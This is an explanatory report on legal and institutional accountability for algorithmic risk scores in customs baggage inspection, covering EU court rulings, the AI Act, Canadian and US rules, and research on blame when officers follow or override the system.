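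But the department still answers the questions about its own system, largely before officers start using it. Nobody can know then how often officers will follow the Dashboard's scores, how many illegal shipments it will miss in daily use, or whether some exporters will face more examinations that find nothing than others will. The department has to measure these things later, using a decision log and some random inspections.

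The questions about protective measures cover audit trails and reasons for decisions, but a department can have sound procedures and still keep poor records. In 2021, CBSA could have truthfully reported that its targeting officers had to keep notebooks and that it regularly reviewed its scenarios. NSIRA did not learn that documents were missing until it asked to see them.

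## Who answers when an officer follows or overrides the system

A good log records which officer opened a suitcase or left it closed, and what the screen displayed at the time, but it does not determine who should answer for the result. Answering can mean explaining the decision to the traveller, paying compensation or facing discipline, and each may fall to a different person or body. Laws in Europe and North America often require a human check on automated results, but they specify much less about how well that check must work.

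### A person must check every passenger-data match

EU countries analyse airline booking data under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016. In each country, a passenger information unit checks the data against databases and risk criteria, then passes some of the matches to customs or the police. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged this system. In June 2022 the CJEU, the EU's highest court, upheld the directive in case C-817/19 but interpreted it narrowly.

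Under the ruling, staff at the unit must review every match themselves before passing it on. They must drop a match if nothing supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if they have reason to believe the processing produced discriminatory results. Each country must give these reviewers clear, objective criteria, and the unit must document both the automated processing and the review. A customs officer who receives a match may not rely on the automated result alone for a decision that significantly affects the traveller. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the officer must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

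The Court had good reason to insist on a review. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), at least five in six of the people flagged by automated analysis were false matches. The positive predictive value was therefore at most about 17%, not far above the 11.4% for a suitcase with two alarms in the worked example. Reviewers evidently spared many innocent travellers further checks. But a match was counted as false because a reviewer rejected it, so we cannot tell from this figure how many correct matches reviewers also rejected.

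The ruling also limits machine learning. According to the Court, the directive's requirement that criteria be "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court reasoned that it might be impossible to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger. The reviewer would then have nothing to check, and the passenger could not effectively argue in court that the result was discriminatory.

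This wording seems to allow a model trained on past data, as long as people examine and approve each new version before use. BAG-INTEL's planned "smart risk engine", which is meant to learn by itself, would need this review and approval for any part that uses booking data. The ruling does not settle whether the ban also covers a later stage, where a passenger-data flag is only one input alongside the dog's response and the scanner's result. An agency could avoid the question by keeping all the weights fixed between approved versions.

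The ruling's limits on how PNR data is used and stored could cause more trouble for a combined baggage score. Authorities may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime that has at least an indirect link to air travel, and may not keep it in a database that also serves other purposes. Customs could therefore use a booking pattern to help find a drug courier, but not a holidaymaker who is a few cartons over the cigarette allowance. BAG-INTEL's published algorithm looks for both narcotics and tobacco. To comply with the ruling, customs would probably have to calculate separate scores and leave booking data out of the ones for minor offences.

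### When the score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Academic writers often use the term "automated decision" more broadly. Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024), in *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*, also apply it to a decision that an immigration officer bases partly on a computer's flag. An agency could try to avoid the GDPR rule by having an officer click "confirm" after every score.

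The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, makes that harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

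The Court held that the score itself was an automated decision, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The effect on the woman was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Where the recipient "draws strongly" on a score, calculating it is prohibited unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies. The Court reasoned that if the score did not count as a decision, nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

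Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the first time the Court had interpreted the provision, and its reach is still unclear. A customs agency that calculates its own scores has the information needed to explain them, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller than it is with a bank. A flag from a separate passenger information unit is closer to the SCHUFA case. Opening a suitcase may not affect someone as significantly as refusing a loan, but a personal search very likely does, and a score that gets the same innocent person stopped on every trip might too.

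If the ruling does apply, the agency's compliance figures become legal evidence. Officers who responded like the 2022 screeners with trays would open 102 of the 564 recommended suitcases, so nobody could say that they drew strongly on the score. Under automatic referral they would open all 564, and the score would in effect be the decision. Automatic referral found more bombs in the experiments with airport screeners, but it is also the arrangement most likely to count as an automated decision.

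The GDPR lets a national law authorise that arrangement with safeguards, which must include the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. The PNR ruling is stricter because it requires a human to review each match before customs acts on it. When customs investigates crimes, an EU directive on data protection in law enforcement applies instead of the GDPR and contains a similar rule.

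### Does a baggage score count as high-risk?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, which include certain systems for law enforcement and border control. The most detailed guide to this classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively.

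According to the draft, an agency cannot keep a system out of the high-risk category by having an officer make the final decision. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that come with a high-risk classification.

| Part of a customs system | Probable status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software that recognises weapons or other objects in a scan | Not high-risk | It assesses objects |
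| Risk score for a cargo consignment | Usually not high-risk | Customs is checking whether goods comply with the rules |
| Risk score for a traveller, used for referral to a closer check | High-risk | It assesses a risk that a person poses |
| Suitcase score that includes the traveller's data | Probably high-risk if it is meant to detect crime | It combines an object's score with a person's |

The last row describes BAG-INTEL's full design, and the draft contains arguments for and against treating it as high-risk. In one of the draft's examples, software flags vehicles for a technical inspection if their journeys are unusually long. The software is not high-risk, even if guards then check the passengers as well, because it has assessed only the vehicle. Customs could argue that a suitcase is like that vehicle. The argument is convincing for a score based on the scan and the dog, but much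 less so once the score includes the owner's route and links to crime.

In another example, closer to BAG-INTEL, an AI system calculates how often travellers on each route overstay, and an ordinary rules engine applies those rates to named passengers to decide whom to refer. Neither part is high-risk alone, but the European Commission treats the combination as a single high-risk system. BAG-INTEL's published aggregation algorithm uses no AI, but this would not exempt the whole system, because AI interprets the scans that feed into the algorithm.

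Whether a system is high-risk also depends on what customs uses it for. The draft excludes administrative work such as collecting duty from the law enforcement category, but includes systems that authorities use to profile people while detecting crimes. A suitcase scan can reveal both a tax matter and a drug offence, so a system designed to find both would probably be high-risk, though a court could disagree.

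Customs has more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk border and law enforcement systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation postponed them and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The European Commission puts the deadline for older systems that public authorities use at 2 August 2030. An agency that installed a baggage score today might therefore run it for more than three years before the high-risk rules applied, unless it changed the design significantly.

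### What the AI Act requires of the person checking

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system must keep automatic logs, and the agency must normally store those under its control for at least six months. That may be too short for customs, because a missed suitcase can come to light much later.

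These articles set no minimum for how many of the system's errors the overseers must catch. An agency could formally comply by training its officers about automation bias and giving them an override button, even if the officers confirmed every wrong score. Awareness may not help much, since explaining to the psychology students why the software fails did not improve their detection.

Technical standards could specify how to test human oversight, but they are late. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers suppliers' quality management. Until the others are ready, an agency has to work out for itself what effective oversight means.

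### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making lets a system decide without a person's direct involvement at impact Levels I and II, but requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The hypothetical project described earlier, which moved from Level III to Level II by earning one more point for protective measures, would therefore also avoid the requirement for a human final decision. Departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision, whatever the level.

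US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide human oversight. People affected should also be able to get a human review and to appeal where appropriate. A traveller cannot use the memorandum to claim damages for a fruitless search.

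Travellers have little recourse under US border law. Officers may search luggage at the border without a warrant or any particular suspicion, so a search that follows a false alarm is usually lawful. In *Kosak v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a statute allowing many negligence claims against the federal government did not cover goods damaged while customs detained them. Travellers who are stopped repeatedly can ask the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme to correct a mistaken identity or a wrong record.

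### An innocent traveller is searched

Suppose the dog and the scanner both raise an alarm, the system recommends opening the suitcase, and the officer opens it and finds only clothes. In the worked example, this happens to 500 of the 564 travellers whose suitcases trigger both alarms. If the estimated 11.4% chance of contraband is accurate and the threshold reflects a lawful policy, nobody has made a mistake. The agency decided in advance that finding contraband in 64 suitcases was worth searching 500 clean ones, and the agency should defend that choice.

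If the dog's handler could see the scanner's flags, the screen still shows 11.4%, but the true figure is 1.6%, and officers who follow the recommendations open 3,996 clean suitcases. Each officer has acted reasonably on the information available. The mistakes came earlier, when one person placed the handler's screen where it showed the scan results and another approved software that assumed the two alarms were independent.

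Responsibility could fall on any of four parties, depending on what each knew and controlled.

| | Officer follows a wrong alarm | Officer overrides a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Ignored clear contrary evidence, or searched roughly or in a degrading way | Did not look at the image, or gave a false reason |
| Supervisor | Let the handler see the scan against instructions | Set a pace that left no time to examine images |
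| Agency | Never checked the displayed probabilities against results | Let officers clear high scores without testing how well they do it |
| Supplier | Overstated the detector's accuracy, or hid the independence assumption | Knew that the display misled users, and did not warn the agency |

The traveller sees an officer open the suitcase but may never learn that an inspection score existed, so a complaint will naturally be about the officer. To complain about the agency's decisions, the traveller would have to find out why customs selected the suitcase.

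In the EU, a traveller can complain to customs, ask to see their personal data, or go to the data protection authority or a court. Under the PNR ruling, people must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue, although customs need not disclose the criteria at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the traveller unless state security is at stake. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems and a right to complain to the authority that supervises the AI market.

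Winning compensation is harder. EU data protection law covers distress as well as financial loss, but the CJEU held in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a claimant must show actual damage as well as a breach. A ten-minute delay from a search would rarely justify a lawsuit, even if the same fault delayed thousands of others. A data protection authority or an auditor is better placed to notice the pattern.

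Suppliers seldom answer to the traveller directly. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that suppliers place on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for a missed connection or discriminatory treatment alone. The agency therefore has to hold the supplier to account through the contract, which should require the supplier to disclose error rates and any assumption that the detectors are independent. The agency can enforce those terms only if it measures the error rates itself.

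### Contraband gets past an override

Now suppose the alarms were correct. The dog and the scanner flagged the suitcase, but the officer thought the framed object was a pair of shoes and left the suitcase closed. Police later found drugs in it. No traveller complains about this kind of error, so an inquiry begins only if the drugs turn up. Investigators then trace the suitcase back to a log entry that records the officer's name, the system's recommendation and the officer's reason for overriding it, which turned out to be wrong.

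In the screen-by-screen example, the score after the first officer's reading was 5.8%, just above the 5% threshold. If a miss does as much harm as 20 inspections, leaving the suitcase closed does as much harm on average as 1.16 inspections, while opening it requires only one. Under the agency's policy, the officer's decision to leave it closed was therefore slightly wrong. The same decision is equally wrong for the 94% of such suitcases that contain nothing, although nobody will investigate those cases.

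The example with officers who respond like the 2022 screeners shows how lopsided the records can be. These officers leave 27 suitcases with contraband closed although the system recommended opening them. Another 34 suitcases with contraband get through because the system did not recommend opening them and no officer decided to open them anyway.

| How the contraband got through | Suitcases | What an investigator finds |
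|---|---|---|
| An officer overrode the recommendation | 27 | A name, a warning and a written reason |
| The system recommended nothing and no officer stepped in | 34 | An automatic entry with no name |

Of the 61 misses, 34 cannot be traced to one person's decision, although people at the agency chose the threshold and the detectors that produced them. Investigators who look only for individual mistakes will examine the other 27 and overlook these 34. They will also overlook the 435 overrides that spared an innocent traveller a search, because nobody knows that those overrides were right.

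A fairer review would judge the override on what the officer knew at the time. The reviewer could see the log and the image among other randomly chosen overrides, without being told what was in the suitcase. If most experienced officers would also have seen shoes, the problem lies in the image display or the procedure. If the officer had cleared 40 suitcases in four minutes, discipline might be justified, but the supervisor should also explain why anyone had to work that fast.

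### Do people blame overrides more?

An officer who overrides the system may be blamed more for a bad outcome than one who follows it. People can easily imagine that the officer could have taken the system's advice, but find it harder to imagine an officer rejecting advice that everyone else followed. An override also departs from normal practice and may require more paperwork. These are reasons to expect unequal blame, but they are not evidence of it. No published experiment appears to have tested the question with customs officers, and the closest studies concern doctors and drivers.

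Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, showed 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment. People seem to consider both the AI's advice and normal professional practice. If officers at an airport normally open every suitcase the system recommends, an officer who leaves one closed goes against both the system's advice and normal practice.

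A later experiment is closer to the case of an officer overriding an alarm. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. The mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI system had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist's mistake was the same.

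Telling the mock jurors how often the AI's alarms were false could make them more lenient. False alarms are common in customs, where about 89% of suitcases with two alarms are clean. An investigator who reads only "system recommended opening" may assume the warning was far stronger than it was. The log should show the probability and the usual share of false alarms next to the recommendation.

Both experiments used invented cases and members of the public with no experience of the work. A customs manager who sees false alarms every day may be more forgiving, or may be under political pressure to find a culprit. The results still give officers a rational reason to follow advice they doubt. If a fruitless search has no consequences for them and a failed override could damage their career, they will inconvenience travellers by opening suitcases that should stay closed under the agency's own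 cost ratio.

### Elish: the nearest person absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for what happened even if they had little control over it. The operator then protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

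Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators misjudged whether a valve was closed, partly because an indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a command to close it, not that it had closed. Investigators and the press still gave much of their attention to operator error. A customs officer whose screen showed a wrong 11.4% would be in a similar position.

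Elish chose well-known accidents to explain the idea, so they cannot show how often it happens. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) offer partial experimental support in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, participants blamed the machine less. An officer who follows a wrong alarm without checking it adds a human error, which may likewise draw attention away from the system's fault.

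A real case had a similar result. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver was supposed to be watching the road. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

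Blame does not always fall on front-line staff, however. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million that December. By then the authorities had wronged thousands of families, and it had taken journalists, lawyers and members of parliament years to uncover the pattern. A single missed suitcase will not attract that much scrutiny, so Elish's prediction seems more plausible for customs' everyday errors than for a national scandal.

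Her argument also applies better to discipline and reputation than to money, because the state usually pays any damages when an officer acts in the course of duty. That helps the traveller, but it does not protect an officer whose manager treats the written reason for an override as an admission of fault. Removing names from the log would protect officers but would make the decisions impossible to audit. It would be better to record just as carefully who approved the threshold, the detector and the fusion model, so that an inquiry can find those names too.

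### Green: justify the system before relying on a human

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some preserve officials' freedom to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, so the policies provide false reassurance and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems and for vendors to avoid responsibility.

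The 2022 screener experiment supports much of this, since both groups with a detector found fewer bombs than they would have by following every alarm. But people do better when they can check the machine's output against other information, as the screeners in the 2025 experiment and the child welfare staff did. Green's claim therefore fits an officer who has only a score of "11.4%" and a closed suitcase, but it is too broad if it also covers an officer who can see a knife in a scan.

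Green proposes that an agency should first show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that any human oversight it relies on works in practice. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve this case before the agency could use the system. This would reverse the usual order in customs. On the public evidence, an airport could not yet make such a case for adopting BAG-INTEL's score, nor could Canada for the Traveller Compliance Indicator, which officers already use.

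Institutional review can fail too. NSIRA found gaps in Canada's targeting scenarios even though they were regularly reviewed. Nobody writing a justification before launch can predict how officers will behave after a year of false alarms. Customs also has a legitimate reason to keep some risk rules secret, which limits what the public can approve. An independent body with access to those rules could examine them on the public's behalf, but it would have to repeat the review regularly with new data.

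Green's proposal would still change who has to answer. At present, an agency can respond to criticism by pointing out that an officer makes the final decision, as Fraport does for its checkpoints and CBSA does for its score. Under his approach, the agency would have to back up that statement by showing how often officers correct the system and how often they make its results worse. In its draft guidelines, the Commission adopts part of this reasoning by not letting human involvement lower a system's risk class, but the AI Act does not require an agency to publish such figures.

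### The case for discretion

Defenders of human judgement argue that scores leave out relevant facts. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, Reuben Binns (2022) argues that treating people as individuals requires someone to consider the merits of each case, because an algorithm can only compare a person with others who share the recorded features. For example, an officer who asks a traveller about an illogical route might learn that they were visiting a dying relative, which the booking record would not show.

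This argument is strong when the officer obtains new information, because questions, documents or an open suitcase can reveal something the score did not include. It is weak when the officer looks at the same image as the software and decides that it seems fine. This difference supports listing the grounds on which an officer may clear a high score alone, and using a second reader in all other cases.

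Discretion also carries a risk of unequal treatment, which its defenders' examples tend to leave out. An officer who listens sympathetically to one traveller may not listen to the next, and stereotypes may influence whom the officer listens to, as they influenced decisions in one of the experiments on selective adherence. Audits for unequal treatment should therefore cover the suitcases that officers clear as well as those they search.

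The other benefit defenders claim is that a human decision-maker can give reasons. A traveller who asks "why me?" can get an answer from a person and argue with it, which is an important part of being treated with respect. Yet others can check those reasons only if the person has to record them, and NSIRA often had to guess why Canadian officers had selected a passenger.

An officer at the counter can explain only what the system reveals. If the screen shows only a number, the officer can truthfully tell the traveller only that the computer recommended a search. If it shows that a dog alerted and the scanner marked an object, the officer can say so, open the suitcase and show the traveller what the object was. Customs will sometimes have to withhold the part of the explanation based on passenger data to protect an investigation. The officer then cannot give a full answer, so the agency needs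 a separate office that can review the whole record and correct it if the traveller complains.
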